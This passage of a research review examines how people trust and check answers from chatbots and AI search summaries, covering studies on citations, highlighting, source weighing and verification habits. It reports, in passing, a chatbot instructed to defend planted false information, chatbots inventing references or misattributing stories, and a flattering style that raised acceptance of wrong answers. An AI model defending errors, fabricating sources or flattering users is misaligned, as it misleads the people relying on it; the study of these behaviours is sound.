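Uncertainty highlighting colours passages by how well web pages support them. Green marks passages for which Google found similar content, and orange marks those for which it found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours, and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers than for those with both. If about half of the highlighted answers were of each kind, the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the overall drop of 0.16 points.

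Li and Aral write that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But they never showed anyone an answer with only green passages, so they can't tell what a sign of high confidence does by itself. The drop in trust isn't necessarily bad. They chose the orange passages because they had found conflicting evidence about them online, which is a good reason for a reader to be less sure.

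People who often used AI trusted the AI-labelled answers more than people who seldom or never used it. People with college degrees and people who had worked in the technology industry also trusted these answers more than others did. Links raised trust by a similar amount for frequent and infrequent AI users, although Li and Aral later suggest that links sway less experienced people more easily. The explanation of how AI search works made no difference on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. It included the claim that Google's system could "significantly mitigate" problems such as hallucination, so it may have promoted the system as much as it warned people about it.

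### From ratings to decisions

Li and Aral recorded how long people spent on each page and how often they clicked. For every extra point of trust, people spent about one second less on a page, out of about 50, and clicked 0.1 times more. Li and Aral take this to mean that trusting people examine AI answers less critically. But trust explained only about a thousandth of the variation in either measure, and the click counts seem to include the clicks people made to enter their ratings. Participants also had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether they would have relied on the answers.

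*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants researched and compared products using either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. People using the language model tool finished faster, were more satisfied, and asked fewer but more complex questions. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using the search engine when the tool gave reliable information, but they tended to accept incorrect information from it too.

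Asking fewer questions saves time but gives people fewer chances to find a page that contradicts the first answer. People who use a search engine can also start with a bad page, but they usually have to look at more than one to compare two products. In this experiment, the language model's main advantage was speed, since it made people no more accurate when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. The model is now old, and current chatbots make fewer mistakes and can do more of the comparison themselves, so the results may be different with them.

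The same researchers ran a second experiment in which some people saw coloured highlighting on information that might be wrong. These people noticed many more of the errors and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. This suggests that the orange highlighting in Li and Aral's study, though it lowers trust in the AI, can help someone choosing a product tell reliable information from unreliable information, because it shows them which parts of the answer to doubt.

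#### What people do with health information

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people about their searches for health information. Nearly all (98%) had used search engines, while 21% had used chatbots. Respondents gave the sources similar ratings for quality and trust. Of those who had used chatbots, 19% had cross-checked the information and 48% had followed the advice. Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

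Yun and Bickmore suggest that people were more cautious about following chatbots' advice. That fits the second figure, but cautious people would normally check more, and these people checked less. Perhaps they saw no point in checking advice they didn't intend to follow, or they asked chatbots about less serious matters. Only 63 respondents had used chatbots for health information, so the true percentages could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

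Whether people follow advice probably also depends on the kind of advice. One participant in Sun and colleagues' study said they would follow advice to drink water and stay in bed but wouldn't take a pill because a website recommended it. A survey that counts both kinds as "following advice" can make one source look more trusted than another just because people ask it about safer things.

Habit also affects which tool people use. Everyone in Mendel and colleagues' survey used both search engines and chatbots for health questions and trusted them about equally, yet 62% usually turned to a search engine first and only 14% to a chatbot. Over the previous year, they had used search engines about seven times and chatbots about five. These figures date from early 2024, and more people use chatbots now.

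In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people think aloud as they searched for health information in the summer and autumn of 2024. Participants used Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa in turn. One task was to find out whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, a question on which the evidence is mixed. Even people who doubted ChatGPT's accuracy valued it for summarising complicated topics and suggesting terms to search for elsewhere.

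This is a reasonable way to use a source one doesn't fully trust. If ChatGPT suggests a search term, the user can judge the term by the pages it brings up, without believing anything else in the reply. This also makes trust rankings less useful for predicting behaviour, since a person may consult the less trusted tool first to find out what to ask the more trusted one.

### Which source deserves more trust

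None of these ratings show which tool is more accurate. Huo reports a direct comparison that NPR ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one along the lines of "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

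They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting how often each tool failed to challenge a false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, but they still debunked the stories more than half the time. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

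This scoring is lenient toward search engines, because a results page passes if it has one accurate link among several false ones. A reader would still have to find that link and believe it over the others. The chatbots' advantage could therefore be larger in real use than in NPR's comparison, at least for people who read only the first result or two.

Other features of the test may have favoured the chatbots. It included Yandex, a Russian search engine, which may have made search engines look worse at handling Russian propaganda than Google alone would have. Half of the questions also contained a false assumption. A chatbot can point this out, but a search engine mainly looks for pages that match the query, and those may well be the pages that spread the false claim. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

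The researchers asked all their questions in English. When they asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, the chatbot DeepSeek repeated the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site that French investigators had linked to the Chinese government. These were different chatbots, so the examples don't isolate the effect of language, but they show that good results in English may not carry over to other languages.

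ChatGPT's warning about the petition is a form of gatekeeping that a plain list of links can't provide, but chatbots don't always do it well. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story. Meta AI attributed another false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

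NewsGuard's earlier results were less favourable to chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes NewsGuard's test of ten AI tools on false claims about politics, health, international affairs and companies. The 2026 test covered different claims and tools, so better chatbots may not fully explain the better results.

For disputed news stories, a chatbot with web access now seems at least as good a starting point as a page of search results, and the best chatbots also answer most questions about the day's events correctly. This nearly reverses the British ranking, in which people trusted search engines more. But 15 propaganda stories are a narrow basis for judging all searches, and fact-checkers had already debunked these stories, which gave the chatbots something reliable to find. When someone looks up a local deadline, there may be only one good page, and a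 search engine can take them straight to it.

### Search pages with AI summaries

Chatbots and search engines are also becoming harder to compare, because search engines now show AI-generated answers themselves. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in October and November 2024, repeating each one for seven countries. In the United States, 42% of the queries produced an AI summary. Across all seven countries, the summaries appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions but only 4% of those looking for a particular website. By July 2026, Google showed a summary for 27 of NPR's 30 questions.

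In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked people how much they trusted "Google / Other search". Some respondents may have been thinking of the links, others of the AI summary above them, and many of both. A person could trust Google more than chatbots while getting most of their answers from Google's own language model. Wardle and colleagues' participants often skipped the summaries to read the ordinary results, but that was in 2024, when the summaries were new. Pew found that six in ten American adults now read them.

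Many chatbots now also search the web. Seymour and colleagues found that people using Copilot inside a web browser drew on their existing beliefs about both chatbots and internet search when deciding how to use it. That makes sense for a tool that combines the two, but it can mislead people if they assume that a fluent summary is based on the same comparison of sources they would have made themselves.

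The overlap also weakens some common advice. In the Penn State interview, Jung's co-author S. Shyam Sundar recommended checking ChatGPT's answers with a tool that doesn't use a language model, such as "classic Google search". Someone who follows this advice today may read an AI summary at the top of the page and stop there. If the chatbot and the summary both took the Friday deadline from the same outdated notice, their agreement is almost no evidence that the date is right. The user would have to open the agency's own page to find out that applications close on Monday.

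## How citations affect belief in an answer

A chatbot that gives Friday as the application deadline may add a link to the agency's website. The link can affect what the user believes in three ways. The user may take it as a sign that evidence exists, since people who cite a source usually have one. The user may also judge the answer partly by the agency's reputation. Finally, the user can open the page and check the deadline.

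A citation lets users check an answer, but it also suggests that evidence exists and lends the answer the source's reputation. Only checking depends on whether the cited page supports the answer. If nobody opens the link, one to last year's notice can have the other two effects just as well as one to the current notice. A vague appeal to "the official notice", which Biswas and Lin found to be far more common than a written web address, can also have these two effects, but it gives the user nothing to open. Citations could therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they could just make people more willing to accept both.

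### An experiment with vetted links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence was slightly higher when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) than when they accepted a right one (5.97).

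Participants then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, including one asking for sources, which ChatGPT often didn't give unless asked. Over both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One participant first accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But in 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer in both rounds. In four of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

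Kim and colleagues used these sessions to design an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. The reply contained an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. The links came from Perplexity, and the researchers found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

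| What Theta's reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was right / wrong (out of 7) | Cases in which people opened a link when Theta was right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 / 4.92 | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 / 5.47 | – |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 / 5.43 | 28.2% / 27.9% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 / 5.61 | 25.0% / 22.1% |

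People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched people's intuition. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation with links and one without. Adding links to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 2. The links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

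#### Who opened the links

It may seem odd that links reduced overreliance when people opened them in only 22% to 28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. (In Warren and colleagues' study, where reading the evidence was a central part of the task, most participants opened every document.) Separating the cases by whether people opened a link explains most of the effect:

| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
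|---|---|---|---|
| Theta gave no links | 72.7% | 80.5% | −8 points |
| Theta gave links and the participant opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1 point |
| Theta gave links and the participant opened at least one | 81.7% | 63.0% | 19 points |

People who opened no links accepted right and wrong answers about equally often. When Theta was wrong, links raised the share of correct final answers by about 8 percentage points. People opened a link in a quarter of cases, and those cases accounted for more than half of the gain because the people who opened links did so much better. Several dozen participants wrote that they had overridden Theta when the linked pages contradicted it.

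The rest of the gain came from people who opened no links and is small enough to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking. But people who opened none spent 1.08 minutes on a question, hardly more than the average of 1.02 minutes when there were no links.

The 19-point gap probably overstates the effect of opening a link, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in general. Even so, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, so opening a page often did not lead them to find the relevant fact in it and act on it.

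#### Explanations that contradicted themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

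Si and colleagues' participants also caught errors this way. However, the contradictions in Theta's explanations arose by accident and affected only three questions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. A contradiction also doesn't help readers who skim past the figures.

### Citations that nobody checks

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues) tested how citations affect trust in an answer when most people ignore them. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any topic and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. The "valid" citations were top Google results for the text of the answer. The "random" ones came from other participants' questions, so they could be unrelated to the answer.

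People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. This would make sense if people treat a citation mainly as a sign that evidence exists, since one citation is enough for that.

Ding and colleagues write that trust rose even when the citations were random, though random citations earned significantly less trust than valid ones. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent in their statistical tests, which probably overstates the evidence. Li and Aral's finding that a broken or irrelevant link barely lowered trust is better evidence that people often miss bad links.

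Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, and they trusted those answers less. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On that view, people checked because they already had doubts. But seeing an irrelevant address could also create doubt, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

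The experiment didn't record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so it can't show whether citations made people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect of citations on trust may also depend on the type of question. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources.

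### Borrowed reputation

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people who get news through AI. Participants said they scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking on them. According to Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, some called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust what the AI told them.

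That reasoning works only if the answer matches what CNN reported. Chatbots can garble a report, leave out important context or credit it to the wrong outlet, as when Meta AI attributed a false story to *Le Point*. In such a case the magazine's reputation is no reason to believe the answer, but a reader who recognises the name can't know this without checking whether the magazine ran the story.

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), draws on interviews with 53 regular chatbot users in India and the United States. Interviewees tended to take linked sources as an assurance of accuracy and rarely felt the need to open them. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" references, then assumed that the answer would be consistent with them. Many called the outlets they used "credible",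 but almost nobody could explain concretely how they judged credibility.

Both samples were small, and Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues avoid estimating how common any of these habits are. People may also click more or less often than they remember. But the interviews fit the low rates of checking in both experiments. They suggest that people who see a familiar outlet's name next to an answer may not check it because they feel the outlet already has.

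### How often citations support the answer

How much harm this does depends on how often the cited page supports the claim. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined the AI summaries. They used a language model trained to check claims against documents, compared a sample of its judgments with human ones, and corrected for its errors. By their estimate, the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

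In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included an instruction to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages. Summaries were also more likely to have no citations on questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found similar problems with scientific citations when it tested three openly available models on unsolved biomedical research questions. Of the 4,649 citations it examined to papers and other records that exist, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The share of wrong papers was 13% for DeepSeek-V4 and 57% for GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 gave only 97 of the citations.

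These figures probably don't apply to everyday questions. Many of the health questions were long and complicated, and the biomedical ones have no settled answer. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google's summaries on non-medical topics in which only 11% of claims lacked support from their citations. People can also easily disagree about what counts as support, especially when a page supports half of a sentence.

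Whether a cited page supports a statement doesn't determine whether the statement is true. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, summaries that were better supported by their citations were no more accurate when judged by criteria that doctors had written. If a user opens a link and finds nothing relevant, the citation is bad, but the answer may still be right. Users who reject every such answer will reject some correct ones.

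This helps to reconcile the experiments. Kim and colleagues gave people links to relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta was wrong, so anyone who read them carefully had a good chance of finding the error. When a real chatbot misinterprets a question, it may cite pages that contain the same mistake or don't address it. Opening the link then won't help much, but the link can still make the answer seem backed by evidence and a reputable source to people who don't open it.

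### Making the evidence easier to check

If people rarely open links, one remedy is to put the evidence next to the answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this in chatbots that analyse data, using citations that opened a small window with the steps and results behind a claim. People rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the computer code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow.

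Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail, an interface that shows which claims in an answer the source papers support. The participants, scientists and engineers at NASA, edited AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. They trusted the language model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (an average of 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but relied on its text about as much. Their reliance scores were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, where 1 means that they left the text unchanged.

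More than half of the participants complained about the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one said it made them rely on the AI more. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface.

The measure of reliance may also have missed some benefits of PaperTrail, which could have helped people make better corrections without making more of them. It counts how many words people changed, so correcting one serious error barely affects the reliance score, while rewriting several accurate sentences for style lowers it a lot.

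#### Full text, passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether people caught errors. They gave 162 US adults answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, for example Canada instead of Scotland. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation. The researchers excluded people who repeatedly failed to open the material.

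The table includes the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. These shares follow from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people could consult | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 45.8 |
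| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 25.4 |

People who saw the paragraphs were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who had the full article. In both groups, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was about 65 points. Those who saw the paragraphs worked faster and were slightly more reluctant to accept answers, perhaps because they rejected some that the paragraphs didn't fully cover. People who saw an AI explanation had a gap below 40 points and trusted the AI behind the answers more. Nearly all of the harm from the explanations was on answers that summarised a finding or listed several things. All three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as a location.

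The explanations were more one-sided than participants had reason to expect. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI asked to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because the group that saw explanations rejected so few right answers. If the AI had been right more than about 82% of the time, and this group had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, it would have been the most accurate. But people vetting answers usually want to catch errors, and this group missed more than half of them.

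The 65-point gap in Irons and colleagues' study is much wider than the 19-point gap among people who opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were very different, but Irons and colleagues' participants knew that the evidence was in front of them and that checking it was their job, two advantages that ordinary chatbot users lack.

### Leaving the model to weigh the sources

A user who doesn't open the sources relies on the chatbot to choose them and to weigh them when they disagree. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages that Google's AI summaries cited with the top five ordinary results for the same questions. The summaries cited only 44.4% of those results. They drew more on commercial health sites such as WebMD and less on academic and government sources, and the pages they cited scored lower on four of six standard criteria for credibility.

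In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh sources they are given. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a particular news site gave a certain figure, usually a wrong one, and asked again. A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more when the site is more reliable.

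The models hardly favoured more reliable sites. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same kind of claim, the models changed their answers more for the reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

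When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability, the ratings matched independent ones moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41, so lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. A user could ask for such a rating as part of a question, but rating the site first made the models take reliability into account only a little more. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for current chatbots. The models also saw one claim at a time instead of several conflicting pages.

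Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 openly available models handle conflicts between sources. They gave the models two descriptions of an invented person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each description came from an invented source. Because everything was fictional, the models could not rely on facts learned in training. Eleven of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users, and all of them tended to favour newspapers with more readers and social media users with more followers.

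The two sets of results are compatible. A model can treat a government agency as more credible than an anonymous social media account without distinguishing much between a careful newspaper and a careless one. Most users would probably agree with preferring the agency, but many of the choices a chatbot makes when it searches the web are more like the choice between the two newspapers.

Schuster and colleagues also found that models often switched to the less credible source's claim when it was repeated, although repetition adds no evidence. If several websites have copied "Friday" from last year's notice, a chatbot that counts each copy as separate evidence could answer "Friday" even though the agency's current notice gives Monday.

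Copies are also becoming easier to produce. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined what ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cite on politics, health and the environment, and found AI-generated pages among the sources. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the models' original preferences between sources. However, users can't tell whether a chatbot has been trained this way.

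## When people check answers and whether they learn from errors

A user who opens the agency's page after a chatbot has given her the Friday deadline will usually find that Friday is right. Since most checks only confirm the answer, it makes sense to check some answers and let others go. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on the error, and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

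p × d × L > k.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that applications really close before Friday, that a user who checks the agency's page would find this out nine times out of ten, and that missing the deadline would mean 20 hours of extra work for her. Checking then saves her 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 hours on average, or 54 minutes, so it is worth doing even if the page takes ten minutes to find.

People can usually judge fairly well how much an answer matters and how much effort it would take to check. Knowing how much to doubt it is harder, because a wrong answer may look just like a right one. If people are no more doubtful when a chatbot is wrong, they will check right and wrong answers equally often.

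### Habitual checkers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links, and the answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. For example, the chatbot might name the malaria mosquito, which kills people but doesn't eat them, instead of a tigress from Champawat in India. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for Google results or use any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

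Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. For all six questions, 82 participants opened ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI summaries), while 63 never opened any and 54 checked only some answers. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to check, 115 participants described checking that depended on the answer. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor participants' familiarity with the topic made a detectable difference to whether they checked.

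People may still take stakes and effort into account. Every question carried the same 10p bonus and took about the same time to look up, so a fixed policy on checking was fairly reasonable. The same people might be more selective in ordinary life, where some answers matter much more than others.

Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's links, and they found the rest themselves. People who rarely click on cited sources, like those in the experiments on citations, may therefore still be checking answers elsewhere.

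People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. But they measured trust after the six questions, when someone who had checked every answer could have found three mistakes. Low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust.

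Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in search results. A search could therefore easily lead back to the same mistake, so d in the formula was low. An agency's current notice would be a much more reliable way to check its deadline.

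People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting these tools as an alternative way to check answers. However, individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than they usually did. People who use several AI tools may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than using them.

#### A friendly chatbot

For about half of the participants, the chatbot began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language, but gave the same facts as the neutral version. The friendly style had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one.

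Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance. Friendliness may make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

Participants who felt more familiar with a topic also agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. The average familiarity rating was only about 2 out of 7, so even these participants mostly knew little about the topic. This fits Capra and Arguello's worry that a little knowledge can make people too trusting. The support is weak because participants rated their familiarity after answering, and accepting an answer may have made them feel more familiar with the topic.

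### What made researchers suspicious

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for their own work. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one. They weren't told beforehand that the study was about checking.

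Stakes affected when participants checked answers. Several waited until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. This saves effort if they discard most of what they find, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter, but did look into where the paper's data came from, which they needed to know.

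Several things made participants doubt an answer:

- It conflicted with something they already knew.
- The wording didn't sound like the paper's authors.
- It made a bold claim without a reference.
- It merged two items that were separate in the original list.
- It listed many more sources than it cited in the text.

Anyone can notice a missing reference, but most of the other signs require some knowledge of the topic or the paper. Participants checked parts of summaries of papers they knew and often accepted summaries of new ones. One participant working on an unfamiliar subject accepted a method they had never heard of as useful, but also asked the chatbot where its ideas had come from because they knew so little about the subject.

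A successful check could also make people stop checking too soon. One participant suspected that a quotation was invented, found both halves of it in the paper, and didn't check the next two quotations, although finding one real quotation is only weak evidence that the others are real.

#### How their checks went wrong

To check answers, participants asked for sources, looked up references in Google Scholar, opened papers and compared chatbots. Looking up a reference elsewhere was a good way to find out whether it existed, but asking the chatbot for sources worked less well. One participant asked three times about a new area of research and got invented references, along with the same two partly relevant links.

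Opening the paper didn't always help either. Searching it for the chatbot's words failed when the chatbot had rephrased the passage. One participant rejected a paper because the research tool Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, a kind of study they didn't want.

Chatbots also made irrelevant answers look relevant by repeating the request in the first paragraph. When one participant asked for papers about storytelling, the reply mentioned storytelling at the top but suggested no papers on it. The participant noticed only later and went back through the conversation to see whether their own request had been unclear.

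These observations are better evidence of why people check answers than of how often they do. The researchers could see a decision only if the participant mentioned it or acted on it, so they missed most quick decisions to accept an answer. Many participants also used GPT-4o, which is no longer current, and better retrieval would prevent some of the broken links and invented references.

### Checking in everyday conversations

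Biswas and Lin looked for checking in a much larger sample of 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. A language model sorted the users' messages by whether they accepted the answer, asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed it.

In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something to check and the user's reply engaged with it. The figures in the first section refer to these answers. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of them. Appeals to outside authority were about 16 times as common in these answers as web addresses. That ratio allows for errors in identifying the appeals, since a human reviewer agreed with only about two-thirds of a small sample.

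Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of those answers. This resembles the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. But Biswas and Lin could identify only conversations, not individual users, so a normally trusting person who got a run of bad answers would look the same as a habitual sceptic.

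The wording of an answer was only weakly related to how users reacted. Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence after an answer that expressed uncertainty. When Biswas and Lin predicted users' reactions from features of the answers, their predictions scored 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based on the topic and type of the opening request and how far the conversation had gone scored slightly higher, at 0.59.

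The 28.7% figure doesn't measure how often people check answers, because the logs don't record link clicks, searches elsewhere or what users privately believed. Someone who opens the agency's page, confirms Friday and returns with another question counts as having accepted the answer, while someone who finds Monday there and returns to complain counts as having disputed it. Users who read the answer and leave, satisfied or not, don't appear in the data. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it is unclear how many objections were justified.

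### Asking the chatbot that made the mistake

These logs directly show people checking an answer only when they ask the same chatbot about it. That is a poor check if the chatbot defends its mistake, as it did in an experiment reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 77 people, recruited from two universities, three kinds of task with a GPT-4 chatbot that had been instructed to include false information and stand by it.

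In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. Experts rank a box of matches last on the moon, where there is no air for a flame, but the chatbot ranked it third. The other tasks were to summarise an article about sneezing and to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip, including wrong admission prices. Participants had 15 minutes for each task.

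Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, then used software to group similar sequences of actions. In the trip task, people who adopted more false information typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who adopted less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In the ranking task, people who adopted less looked at the chatbot's answer, then completed the ranking on their own, while those who adopted more kept going back to the chatbot.

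The result for copying partly reflects how the errors were measured. Liu and colleagues counted the planted errors in each final itinerary, so people who pasted more of the chatbot's text were likely to include more of them. In the summary and trip tasks, people who adopted less false information spent time reading the task page before they turned to the chatbot. Some said they had first formed their own rough idea, which would have given them something to compare the answer with.

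One group in the ranking task had doubts but still adopted a lot of false information. They paused, then asked the chatbot questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant discussed their disagreements with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me." Liu and colleagues suggest that such people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence, although the task didn't allow outside sources.

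This pattern came from only nine people, and the researchers picked it out from many candidate patterns. An ordinary chatbot, not instructed to defend an error, might have corrected itself. But it might also repeat the error, since it would often rely on the same training data or web page as before. The agency's notice doesn't depend on the chatbot, so it is a much better check on the deadline.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

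People who check few answers could still become better at judging a chatbot over time if they learn from the errors they find. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, including the one mentioned in the first section.

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which side to argue, so that on the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

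The table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question.

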